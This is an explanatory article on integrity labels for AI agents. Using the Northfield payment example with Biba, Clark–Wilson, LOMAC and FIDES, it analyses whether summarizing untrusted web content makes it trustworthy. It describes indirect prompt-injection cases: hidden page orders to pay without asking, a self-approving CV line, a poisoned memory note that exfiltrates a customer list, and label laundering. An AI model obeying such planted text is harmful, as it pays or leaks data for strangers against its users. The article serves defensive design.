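# Integrity levels for AI agent inputs: does summarizing untrusted content make it safer?

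## Why the label on a summary matters

An integrity level is a label on a piece of data that records how much trust is placed in the sources that influenced it. A higher level means more trust. Security engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for shared military computers. It is now being used again for AI agents, which are language models that read web pages, emails and files and then act on a user's behalf. Strangers may have written any of that material. In some systems, one model summarizes a page and another model, which can act, works from the summary. The designer of such a system has to decide whether the summary keeps the page's low integrity level or gets a higher one.

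### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that offers it tools for operations such as searching the web, editing a file or sending money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and details such as a payee and an amount. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists tools that run commands, edit files and start further agents. The ability to act changes the security problem. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, which turns source code into machine operations. The concern is that the agent will perform an operation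 the user never intended.

The context window is all the text the model can use to produce its next word. In an agent, it holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results. The program joins these into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts markers between the parts to show where each came from. Developers train models to rank the parts, so that they treat a user's request as a command and a web page as material to read. The markers are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they do not create a hard security boundary.

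Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending commands and values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate place for instructions and data.

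Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can lower the rate of successful attacks but can't guarantee that the next one will fail. A model that has to infer from the text itself which parts are commands relies on cues an attacker can write, including imitation markers, so some text must exist that the model will mistake for a command. The argument is one of principle, with only a sketch of a proof, and the paper gives no estimate of how often a well-trained model will fail.

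*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also provides direct evidence that the markers are weak. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical web text wrapped in different markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took passages in the style of the model's own reasoning and marked them as user text. The classifiers still gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning, so the style outweighed the label. A summary is a milder case than forged reasoning, but it is also text in a model's style, and an acting agent may trust it more than it would trust the original page.

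### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content an agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with introducing the term "prompt injection" and Greshake and colleagues with adding the indirect form. In an example from David C, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

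Such instructions are already on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) found that about 70% of the instructions they collected were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Most failed when the researchers tested them on 13 models, though smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of cases. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that a page can contain an injection without the attack succeeding.

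An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it commands. Qu and colleagues describe a research paper that biases an agent that reviews papers in its favor by calling itself the best work in its field. The agent doesn't mistake the praise for an order, but it has to read the paper to judge it, so it cannot avoid the praise. A filter that looks for commands would miss this, and a faithful summary may well repeat the praise.

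### Integrity, confidentiality and truth

Computer security treats integrity and confidentiality as separate goals. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines integrity in its entry on *information security* as guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction, and confidentiality as keeping to authorized limits on who may see it. A tax office's published rates are open to everyone and still need high integrity. An anonymous tip in a locked mailbox is confidential but has low integrity. Attacks on agents often involve both goals. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger because a stranger's text determined what it did, a failure of integrity has caused a loss of confidentiality.

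Integrity is also different from truth. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes a memory store for agents in which each entry gets a trust label according to the channel it arrived on. A stranger's web page is labeled untrusted even if it gives a firm's correct phone number while the firm's own directory still has the old one. Because the label doesn't depend on whether an entry is true, a program can assign it without knowing the facts. But the label only correlates with malice, so a defense built on it cannot be complete. Kenneth Biba similarly wrote in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) that a program has integrity if it can be relied on to keep to a defined code of behavior, whether or not that code is a good one.

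### One page, followed twice

A bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a 4,800-euro invoice from a supplier, Northfield Printing. The invoice lacks an account number, so the agent searches the web and finds a page about the firm by an unknown author. One model, the summarizer, reads the page and writes a short summary. It has no tools, so it can only produce text. A second model, the acting agent, can make payments and reads the summary but never sees the page.

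The page's code contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to pay immediately without asking anyone. An ordinary sentence in the visible text gives the firm's new account number, following a change of banks in March. The summarizer correctly drops the hidden instruction and writes that Northfield Printing changed banks in March and now takes payments to an account ending in 4471.

Suppose first that the surrounding program keeps labels. It marks the page as untrusted on arrival because the page comes from the open web, and it marks the summary the same way because the summarizer drew on the page. The acting agent reads the summary and requests a payment to the new account. Before executing the request, the program checks the label on the account number. Its rules require payee details to come from a trusted source, so it holds the payment and prompts the bookkeeper to check the number with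 the supplier. This adds a phone call even if the number is genuine.

A program might instead save the summary of the same page without the mark. Because the text came from the company's own model, the program files it with other internal data. When the acting agent requests the same payment, the check finds an internal source and approves it. No model made an error, since the summary was accurate and the acting agent did what the bookkeeper wanted. But if the unknown author invented the number, the 4,800 euros have gone to a stranger, and the log lists an in-house model as the number's source.

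This loss of the mark is called laundering. Untrusted content comes out of a step with a higher integrity level, or with no label, though nobody with the authority to vouch for it has done so. The effect can take weeks to appear. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the content as a note in its own words. In a later session, the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the list.

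The two-model arrangement is in everyday use. When Claude Code fetches a web page, a small, fast model reads it, and for most fetches the main model gets only the small model's answer. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design" because the answer may omit anything outside the question. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also has an "analyst" agent read the page by default, so the full page never enters the main agent's context window. A system can keep the page out of the main model's context window without keeping the page's label on the summary.

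### Risk and label

People debating summaries often conflate how likely a summary is to cause harm with who could have influenced it.

In an example with invented figures, the hidden order might lead the acting agent to pay without asking in 30 runs out of 100 if it read the Northfield page directly, but in only 1 run out of 100 if it read the summary instead. The summary would cut the risk from the hidden order thirtyfold. But it would still contain the account number from the page, which the page's unknown author could choose.

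With any summarizer, everyone who could have influenced a page could also have influenced a summary that depends on it, as could whoever wrote the summarizer's instructions and whoever built the model. Better filtering reduces what the page's author can achieve but doesn't eliminate the author's influence. Even if the summarizer can answer only yes or no, the page's wording can change the answer.

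The two questions also need different kinds of evidence. The likelihood of harm depends on the model, the task and the attacker's skill, so someone has to measure it, and the result may not hold for the next model or attack. Answering the question of influence requires records. Biba had already noted that stopping indirect sabotage requires knowing both the ultimate source of information and the path it took. Karunanidhi separates the questions similarly and observes that a system can sometimes determine how much to trust a text even when it cannot tell whether the text is dangerous. In Karunanidhi's tests, a screening system with a good record against injections let through every plainly worded false statement, although the channel each one came from was known.

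### Two views of the summary

On one view, a good summarizer removes the attack and so makes the whole pipeline safer. Its task is to report what the page contains on some subject, so it should leave out instructions addressed to AI systems. Summarizing also removes hidden text and odd formatting, and the acting agent never sees the attacker's exact words. An attack's success can depend heavily on its wording. When Ye and colleagues had a model rephrase forged reasoning but keep the argument, the attack's success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. And if the page does hijack the summarizer, the summarizer has no tools to misuse. Anthropic lists the separate context window for web pages among Claude Code's safeguards against malicious prompts, while warning that no system is completely immune. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) goes further and describes the summarizer as a possible "decontamination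 stage". In Wang's tests, which used openly worded attacks, some models passed on none of the planted instructions, though others passed on all of them.

A practical argument also supports this view. An agent that works on the web all day reads almost nothing but untrusted content. If a summary can never be trusted more than its source, however carefully it is processed, the agent must keep interrupting its user or give up much of its usefulness. A designer who has measured a large drop in risk would like to relax some of the agent's restrictions as a result.

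The opposing view is that a summary still carries the attacker's influence, now in the agent's own words. Rewriting may help the attacker by removing odd phrasing that would have alerted a filter or a human reader. Louck concludes that the label must reflect where the content originally came from, however many times it is rewritten. An action based on untrusted content then needs fresh approval from the user or confirmation from independent trusted sources. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agent memory, applies the same rule, so summaries of untrusted content stay untrusted and summarizing alone confers no authority. David C recommends a broader rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule came out of an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista.

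The summarizer may remove nearly every planted order, and the page's author may still have picked the account number, so both views can be right about the facts. They disagree about what the program should do when the acting agent requests the payment. If a long record of successful filtering is enough to treat the summary as trusted, the payment may go ahead on the summary alone. Louck argues that it is not enough, because whoever writes the next page can write one that the summarizer will faithfully repeat.

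## What the Biba and Clark–Wilson integrity models say about a summary

In the Northfield example, the designer must decide how to label text that a trusted component wrote after reading an untrusted source. Kenneth Biba gave three answers in a 1977 report for the research corporation MITRE, and David Clark and David Wilson published a fourth in 1987. Biba was working on a shared computer for the US Air Force, while Clark and Wilson had banks and accounting departments in mind. Their rules apply to any program that reads one thing and writes another, so they cover summaries even though they don't mention them.

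### Biba's three policies

Biba divides a computer system into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which are files and other stores of data. Each subject s has an integrity level i(s), and each object o has a level i(o). A small trusted component, the reference monitor, checks every attempt to read or write against these levels. Biba's military scheme has many levels, but two are enough for the Northfield case. The payment system gets the high level because a wrong entry there costs money, and the web page gets the low level because anyone could have written it.

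The three policies share one rule for writing, which stops a low-integrity program from altering a high-integrity file. They differ in what happens when a subject reads something less trusted than itself.

| Policy | Subject s reads object o | Subject s writes to object o |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only if i(s) ≤ i(o) ("no read down") | Only if i(o) ≤ i(s) ("no write up") |
| Low-water-mark | Always, but i(s) then becomes min(i(s), i(o)) | Only if i(o) ≤ i(s), using the lowered i(s) |
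| Ring | Always, and i(s) stays the same | Only if i(o) ≤ i(s) |

Under strict integrity, the acting agent runs at the high level and may not read the page or its summary. A summarizer running at the low level could read the page, but it could write only low objects, which the acting agent may not read. Under Biba's rule for calls, a subject may call only subjects at or below its own level, and a call that returns an answer counts as two calls, one in each direction. The acting agent could therefore start a low summarizer but not receive its reply. Claude Code's web-fetch tool delivers its summary as this kind of reply.

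Biba proves that under strict integrity no chain of programs can move information to a higher integrity level. Suppose a program s reads object A and writes object B, and let i be the integrity level. The reading rule gives i(s) ≤ i(A) and the writing rule gives i(B) ≤ i(s), so i(B) ≤ i(A). If another program reads B and writes C, then i(C) ≤ i(B) by the same argument, and so on. The proof doesn't depend on what the programs do to the text, so a copy, translation or summary can't have a higher level than its source.

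The no-read-down rule often prevents an agent from doing its job. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the rule to a two-model agent by keeping all untrusted content away from the privileged model. This works for tasks that an agent can complete without reading such content, but the bookkeeper's task requires reading it, because the account number is on the page. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have a worse problem, since a screen usually mixes trusted and untrusted material. The paper concludes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless.

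Under the low-water-mark policy, the summarizer may start high and read the page, but reading it lowers the summarizer to the page's level, so it can then write only a low summary. The acting agent may read that summary, but doing so lowers the agent too, and the reference monitor then refuses its request to the payment system. Biba proves for this policy too that information can't end up at a higher level than its source. Because the whole agent has dropped, it can't pay any supplier, even one whose details are in the company's own files, whereas the program in the earlier example held a payment because of the label on one account number. David C advises that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it processes, which is a version of this policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds the same rule into a programming framework for agents and calls it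 a "low watermark" policy.

The ring policy lets the summarizer read the low-integrity page and keep its high integrity level. It may then write a high-integrity summary, which the reference monitor will allow the acting agent to read and use for a payment. The policy therefore permits the account number to move from a low-integrity page to a high-integrity summary, which is laundering unless someone has independently vouched for the summarizer.

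Lecture slides from Purdue University attribute the differences to each policy's assumptions about programs. The ring policy assumes that a program can process any input correctly and produce output of a given level. The low-water-mark policy assumes that a source may contaminate a program, but that the program adds no low-integrity material of its own. Even this milder assumption is doubtful for a language model, which can invent an account number after reading only trusted files. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, therefore counts the model itself as an input of the lowest level. Whatever the model writes to memory stays untrusted until the memory's owner approves it.

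### Do agent frameworks follow the ring policy?

A framework that passes unlabeled summaries to the acting agent resembles a ring-policy system. The summarizer reads anything, is still treated as an in-house component, and produces text that the acting agent can use freely. According to Hu and colleagues, production agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep tool results and conversation summaries across sessions without tracking where the material came from or what it may cause the agent to do.

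The comparison with the ring policy fits how these agents read data, but it is too generous about how they write it. The ring policy still assigns levels and stops a low-integrity program from writing to a high-integrity store, whereas a framework without labels has no levels to compare. Production agents do ask the user before risky tool calls, but Hu and colleagues point out that these checks ignore where a call's arguments came from. A user who sees a request to pay Northfield Printing may approve it without learning that the account number came from a stranger's page.

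Under the ring policy, Biba's report for MITRE makes each subject responsible for validating what it reads, because no outside control stops it from reading corrupt data. Someone must also verify that the program does this. If an authorized party had verified that the summarizer validates its input, a high label on the summary would no longer count as laundering. A framework that accepts summaries from an unverified model adopts the ring policy's freedom to read without meeting the verification requirement.

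Such a framework could also be described as having a single level. If every subject and object has the same level, all three policies allow every read and write. The ring comparison is more informative when a framework first marks outside text, for example by labeling a fetched page as a tool result, and then drops the mark when it saves a summary among the agent's notes.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

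Businesses need their records to match one another and the facts, and a trusted clerk can make them wrong with a typing error. Young's University of Texas at Austin lecture *The Clark-Wilson Model* gives the example of a bank, where the funds at the start of the day plus that day's deposits minus withdrawals should equal the funds on hand.

Clark and Wilson use the term *constrained data items* for data that a system must keep valid, such as the bookkeeper's list of suppliers and their account numbers. Other data, such as a web page or something a user types, are *unconstrained data items*. Only a *transformation procedure*, a program certified for the purpose, may change constrained items. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that they are in a valid state, much as an accountant reconciles a ledger. *Separation of duty* splits a sensitive change between people, so that the clerk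 who enters a new account number can't also approve it.

The model has five certification rules, which people must satisfy when they approve a procedure, and four enforcement rules, which the computer applies:

- C1: Verification procedures must ensure that constrained items are valid at the time of the check.
- C2: Transformation procedures must take constrained items from one valid state to another.
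- C3: The assignment of procedures to users must respect separation of duty.
- C4: Transformation procedures must log what they do.
- C5: A procedure that takes unconstrained input must perform only valid transformations, or reject the input, for every possible value of that input.
- E1: Only certified procedures may change constrained items.
- E2: Users may reach constrained items only through procedures that the system authorizes them to run on those items.
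- E3: The system must authenticate each user who tries to run a procedure.
- E4: Only someone with the authority to certify a procedure may change its list of authorizations, and that person may not run the procedure.

Under these rules, the Northfield page is unconstrained, and so is its summary unless the summarizer is a certified procedure. The account number can enter the supplier list only through a procedure that meets C5.

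### Rule C5 and free text

C5 lets low-integrity input become high-integrity data, which Biba's strict policy never allows. But C5's condition must hold for every possible input, including those an attacker would choose, so a summarizer that handles 99% of test pages correctly doesn't meet it.

A reviewer can establish what a small parser can output by reading its code. For example, a parser might accept text only if it consists of one to five digits, a decimal point and two more digits, with a value between 0.01 and 10,000.00, and reject everything else. Any input then leads either to a rejection or to one of exactly a million amounts. If an attacker fills the field with a long appeal for immediate payment, the parser rejects the text and has no way to act on it. A parser that accepts only dates works in the same way.

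Certifying a free-text summarizer would first require a definition of a valid output. Nobody has a definition of a fair summary that a program could check, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is fair. Even with a definition, the certifier would have to show that the model meets it on every possible page. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of those pages, since twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10^80 sequences. A reviewer can't reason from written rules instead, because a model has no short set of them. If Bhattarai and Vu are right that training can't guarantee that the next attack will fail, no amount of training will make a model meet C5.

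Even a proof that a summarizer is faithful on every possible page wouldn't justify adding the Northfield summary to the supplier list, because the account number could still be false. A certificate covers only the property that the certifier checked. Faithfulness to the page is useful to someone reading the summary, but the supplier list must contain the supplier's real account number.

Parsers have a similar limit. One that checks the length and check digits of an account number will accept the attacker's account because it is a real bank account. Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duty to keep records consistent with the outside world. In the bookkeeper's case, someone who had no part in proposing the payment could phone Northfield Printing. Louck traces a rule for agent memory back to separation of duty. The rule requires support from at least two independent parties before content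 gains authority.

A procedure that includes a model can still meet a narrow version of C5. The summarizer could extract an amount from the page and pass it to the amount parser. The certificate would then cover the parser, and only an amount could get through, however badly the model behaved. The page's author could still influence which of the million amounts came out. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do with data, similarly counts registered sanitizers and schema validators, which check data against a fixed format, among its trusted components, but not the model.

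### What happened when engineers used these rules

Biba's report for MITRE warned that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program's level can only fall, so reading a lower-level file can stop it from changing files it needs to change until it is restarted. Biba also considered a variant in which a file's level falls when a lowered program writes to it. He predicted that careless programs would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level in use. A third variant blocks nothing and only records a "corruption level" for each file, which is the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. This record would at least have corrected the Northfield log, which listed an in-house model as the source of the account number.

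*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an attempt to make the low-water-mark policy tolerable for ordinary Linux users. LOMAC has two integrity levels. System programs and configuration files are high, while network connections and most users' files are low. When a high process reads from the network or from a low file, LOMAC lowers the process, which can then no longer change high files. LOMAC can't distinguish a process that has read harmless data from one that an attacker has taken over, so it lowers both.

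An early prototype of LOMAC had a fault that closely resembles the problem of passing on a summary. *LWM* (Fraser, 2000), a message to a developers' mailing list, describes two commands joined by a pipe, which feeds one program's output into another. The first command listed the running processes and the second displayed the list. The first read some low-integrity system data, so its own level dropped, and LOMAC then stopped it from writing to the pipe, which was still high. The user saw no output. Another developer argued that real systems need to leave terminal data in pipes unlabeled, because otherwise every process along the pipeline loses integrity in turn. Fraser treated all the processes in one job as a unit, so they dropped together and the data got through. A later version gave pipes their own levels. Both versions lowered the process that read the data, because Unix programs use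 pipes too often for a security system to ignore them.

A summary handed from one model to another is like the data in that pipe. If the summary is unlabeled, the pipeline runs smoothly, but the acting agent keeps privileges it should have lost when it read the summary. Lowering only the summarizer's integrity level can break the pipeline. Lowering both models' levels lets the text through and removes the acting agent's power to make payments.

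LOMAC also needed exceptions. Fraser let the program that writes the system log keep its level whatever it read, because its job is to take messages from low processes and put them in a high file. The program that fetches network settings and the one that lets administrators log in remotely were also exempt. Fraser acknowledged that an attacker who took over an exempt program could damage the high part of the system. A low process can also choose the words of a message that ends up in the log, so any program that trusts the log is relying on that process. Exempting a summarizer would create the same path from low to high. LOMAC's other route upward was a separate tool that copied low files into the high area and logged the copying. Fraser expected administrators to check the files by hand before using it.

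In January 2001, Fraser reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of the laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The scientist, who was using the machine lightly, didn't notice for 11 days. LOMAC went unnoticed because Fraser had left most of a user's ordinary work at the low level, where LOMAC offers no protection. An earlier configuration with three levels protected more but forced people to run separate text editors for files at different levels.

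Other systems also had to loosen the rule. Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, found that many applications couldn't run if every process dropped after possible contamination. They added narrower exceptions than LOMAC's. A remote-login program, for example, could receive network traffic without dropping, but still dropped if it read a low-integrity file. Their group used prototypes for a few months and needed only a small number of exceptions. Shan (2016), in *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks*, reported that spreading a suspicion mark along every flow of information could mark a very large number of files and processes. An intruder could cause this deliberately to slow the system down. Shan's design mainly follows executable files and messages between processes, and uses separate write protection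 for important data files. This approach suits an operating system better than an agent, since any sentence an agent reads can affect what it does.

Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* makes the failure happen earlier. Programs often crash if they lose permission to write to a file they have already opened, so the system doesn't let a program open a low-integrity file if reading it would cause such a loss. With a similar check, an agent could learn before opening the Northfield summary that reading it would end its ability to make payments. It could then pay the suppliers whose details are already on file first, though it would still need help with Northfield.

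Young remarks in *Modeling Integrity*, another lecture in the same course, that only strict integrity had much lasting influence among Biba's three policies. Designers of agent systems have nonetheless returned to the low-water-mark rule, since an agent that can't read untrusted text is of little use for web research. Their systems therefore also drift toward low integrity. An agent that keeps one context window all day and reads a web page at nine in the morning will stay at low integrity until someone restarts it. Tracking labels on separate pieces of data can limit the drift.

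### A lighter version of Clark–Wilson

The Clark–Wilson model ran into trouble because few organizations could afford its certification. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, observed that most widely used systems ran without any verified protection of this kind. Their alternative, CW-Lite, drops the proof that programs behave correctly and keeps the control over what flows between them. If information flows from subject s1 to subject s through an input channel I, then

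flow(s1, s, I) and not filter(s, I) ⇒ i(s1) ≥ i(s).

A trusted program may take unfiltered input only from sources at its own level or above. Input from lower sources has to come through a channel that the developer has marked as a filter. The original model requires a filter on every channel because a programmer can't know in advance which ones will carry untrusted data. Shankar and colleagues used the computer's access rules to identify those channels, and their tools found dangerous permissions in the default settings for two common programs, the remote-login server OpenSSH and the file server vsftpd. They also showed that a checker can find a violation of Biba's rule by examining each step from an untrusted subject to a trusted one, without tracing the data's whole history. In the Northfield pipeline, if the summarizer is low, that step occurs when the acting agent receives the summary.

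CW-Lite checks that a filter exists and leaves its correctness to the developer. A framework's developer could therefore mark the summarizer as the filter between the web and the acting agent, and the system would pass. The lack of a formal proof isn't a sufficient objection to this, because most filters in ordinary software have no proof either, and people rely on them every day. But a conventional filter enforces restrictions that its developer can write down and a reviewer can inspect, such as the permitted length of a field. For a free-text summarizer, the reviewer has mainly a record of past tests, and new attacks may differ from the ones tested. Marking the summarizer as a filter would record a developer's decision to accept that risk, but the summary would still lack the certification that C5 requires.

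### Sound labels and rates of harm

These guarantees all depend on the first labels being correct. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's rules to agents and identifies this as a weak point. Most designs label everything the user enters as trusted. If the bookkeeper pastes a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request, the system labels it high-integrity, and later steps pass on the wrong label without breaking any rule.

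If the first labels are correct, we can use the theory to determine whether a later label is sound. A high label on the Northfield summary is unsound under the strict and low-water-mark policies. Under the ring policy and Clark–Wilson, it needs a verification that nobody has carried out, and good test scores for the summarizer do not count as that verification.

The theory can't predict how often harm will occur, because the minimum of a high and a low level is low however many planted orders the summarizer passes on. To estimate a rate, Narisetty and colleagues had to run attacks. They used a small open-weight model to test Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules on what the agent may do. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack they wrote with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6%. They caution that they tested only one weak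 model and one attack template, so a stronger model or a more determined attacker could produce quite different figures under the same rules.

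## Tracking labels through a language model

LOMAC lowered the integrity level of an entire program after the program read one low-integrity file, and an agent under the same rule can't pay any supplier after reading one web page. Taint tracking instead labels each piece of data and computes a new label whenever a program copies or combines data. Engineers have long used it in ordinary software, where the code shows which inputs go into which outputs, but a language model has no code that shows this.

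### Sources, propagation and sinks

A taint tracker needs a list of sources, a list of sinks and rules for how taint propagates between them. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source for agents as any tool whose result may contain an attacker's text, such as a web search, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends email. A dynamic tracker applies the propagation rules while the program runs.

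Suppose a bookkeeping program reads a price from a web page, reads a shipping fee from the company's files and adds the two. The tracker marks the price as untrusted when it arrives. The total is untrusted too, because it was computed from the price. The shipping fee stays trusted, since nothing from the page went into it. If the program passes the total to a payment function, the tracker finds an untrusted value at a sink and can stop the payment.

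The page's influence on the total is explicit, because content from the page went into it. Influence can also be implicit. If the program marks an invoice as urgent whenever the page contains the word "overdue", no text moves from the page to the invoice, but the page still determines the mark. A tracker can catch this in ordinary code because the branch is visible. It gives every value set inside the branch the condition's label, so it labels many more values as untrusted.

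Operating systems can do something similar with whole files and processes. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which tracks secrets on a Linux machine. A process becomes tainted when it opens a sensitive file, and it then taints the files it writes and the processes it starts. A tainted process may send data only to destinations that follow from the user's request. Tool output reaches an agent through a pipe, so after one sensitive result the agent and every command it starts stay tainted for the rest of the session. Argus has to taint all of them because the operating system can't observe what is copied inside the model.

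### Why a model's output takes the lowest label

A model computes each token from all the tokens before it, and each token it produces becomes input for the next. Any input token may therefore influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues observe in *GIF* (2026). If x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of text in the context window and i is the integrity level, the only simple rule that can't miss an influence is

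i(output) = min(i(x₁), i(x₂), …, i(xₙ)).

The low-water-mark rule, applied to a single model call, gives the output the lowest integrity level among its inputs. The Northfield summarizer reads trusted instructions and an untrusted page, so its summary is untrusted whatever it contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through models an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all its inputs.

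The rule catches every influence, but it also produces false positives. Security researchers call the resulting spread of low-integrity labels "label creep". Once nearly everything in a session is labeled untrusted, the labels no longer help a program decide which actions to allow.

### The labeled loop in FIDES

FIDES is an agent design from Microsoft that applies the minimum rule and then limits how much text the rule affects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The paper orders labels by where data may flow, with T at the bottom because trusted data may go anywhere, and U at the top. Combined data takes the higher label. In Biba's ordering, higher means more trusted, so the same rule takes the minimum and allows the same flows.

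The program around the model keeps a history of the conversation and a label for that history. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program adds the newest message to the history. If the message has a lower level than the history, the history drops to that level.
2. The model reads the history and responds. Its response gets the history's level.
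3. If the response is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get that level too.
4. The program checks the call against a security policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the call and all its arguments must be trusted. Otherwise the program blocks it.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the lowest level among the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same level.

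With only these steps, the bookkeeper's agent has LOMAC's problem, because one untrusted page lowers the history for every later payment.

FIDES avoids the drop by keeping the page out of the history. When a tool result has a lower level than the history, the program stores it in a variable with its label and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the program substitutes the contents just before the policy check. If the history is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted text wouldn't help, so the program shows it in full. Parts of a single result can also have different labels, so the model might see an email's authenticated sender address and date but only variable names for the subject and body.

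A tool call can now be trusted while one of its arguments is not. In the Northfield case, the decision to pay follows from the bookkeeper's request, but the account number comes from the page. The policy in step 4 requires both to be trusted, so it blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues also discuss a looser policy that requires only the decision to be trusted. It would block the page's hidden order but allow the payment to the false account. A policy can also set different conditions for each argument. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text.

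### Summarizing three emails under different planners

In one task that Costa and colleagues work through, a user asks an agent to summarize the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to a colleague over Slack. The emails are untrusted because anyone can send one. The result depends on the planner, the part of the agent that chooses each step.

| Planner | Steps | Decision to send | Summary |
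|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the emails; write a summary; send it | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Variable-passing | Store the emails in a variable; open it; write a summary; send it | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Variable-passing with a quarantined model | Store the emails in a variable; have the quarantined model summarize them into a second variable; send that variable | Trusted | Untrusted |

With the basic planner, the model that chooses the tool calls also reads the emails. If an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the model may follow it. The model's call to send a message is labeled untrusted even when no email contains an attack, because the label records what could have influenced the call.

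The planning model can forward the emails without reading them by using variables alone. But to summarize them, it has to open the variable, and the model's history then drops to the untrusted level. The later call to send the summary is therefore untrusted, as before.

With a quarantined model, the planning model doesn't need to open the variable. The quarantined model has no tools and works in a separate context window. The planning model calls it to summarize the variable, and the program stores the summary in a second variable without showing it to the planning model. The planning model then has the program send the second variable to the colleague. The planning model could choose these steps from the user's request alone, so the decision to send is trusted. The summary is still untrusted because FIDES gives it the lowest integrity level among the planning model's context and the variables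 that went into it.

The decision to send would remain trusted even if the quarantined model summarized badly, because the planning model never reads the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could still instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. An attacker could also instruct it to include a false account number. The looser policy allows the agent to send such a message, while the stricter one would block every message based on the emails.

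### When the message loses its label

The colleague may also have an agent, which reads the message in Slack and perhaps acts on it. In the formal model of FIDES, the label stays with the data because step 5 also labels whatever a tool writes. But Slack is outside that program, and an ordinary message has no field for an integrity label. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues attached labels when tools read data. If the colleague's agent does the same and labels messages by sender, it will mark this message as trusted because it came from a coworker. The text from the outsider's email then has a trusted label, even though the first agent followed its rules.

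In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this problem that needs only one agent. If one tool is allowed to send private data in messages and another returns sent messages marked as public, an agent can remove the private label by sending a message to its own user and reading it back. They warn that the same path can turn untrusted data into trusted data, so every tool has to follow the labeling policy.

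The simplest remedy is to store the label with the text. The agent in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores labels with the results it keeps between requests, so a later request gets each value back with its original label. Two agents that communicate through Slack would need a shared format for labels, and the second agent would have to trust the first to set them correctly. Without such a format, the receiving agent could give a channel the integrity level of the least trusted text that anyone might post there. The sending agent could also refuse to post untrusted text to a channel that others treat as trusted, as Biba's writing rule requires. Zhong and colleagues take this approach and class message sending as an action that requires high integrity. They warn that posting a summary of an untrusted website to a channel could spread an injection "like a virus". FIDES's test policies were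 more permissive and allowed some Slack messages from an untrusted context if the messages contained no links and leaked nothing confidential.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The quarantined model comes from the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits him with the pattern and names FIDES and CaMeL as systems that implement it. A quarantined model without access to tools reads the untrusted content, and a privileged model that can call tools doesn't see that content. The two-model arrangements in Claude Code and Strands Agents also use a separate model to read the web page, but their main model reads the answer, while the privileged model in Willison's pattern refers to the answer only by name.

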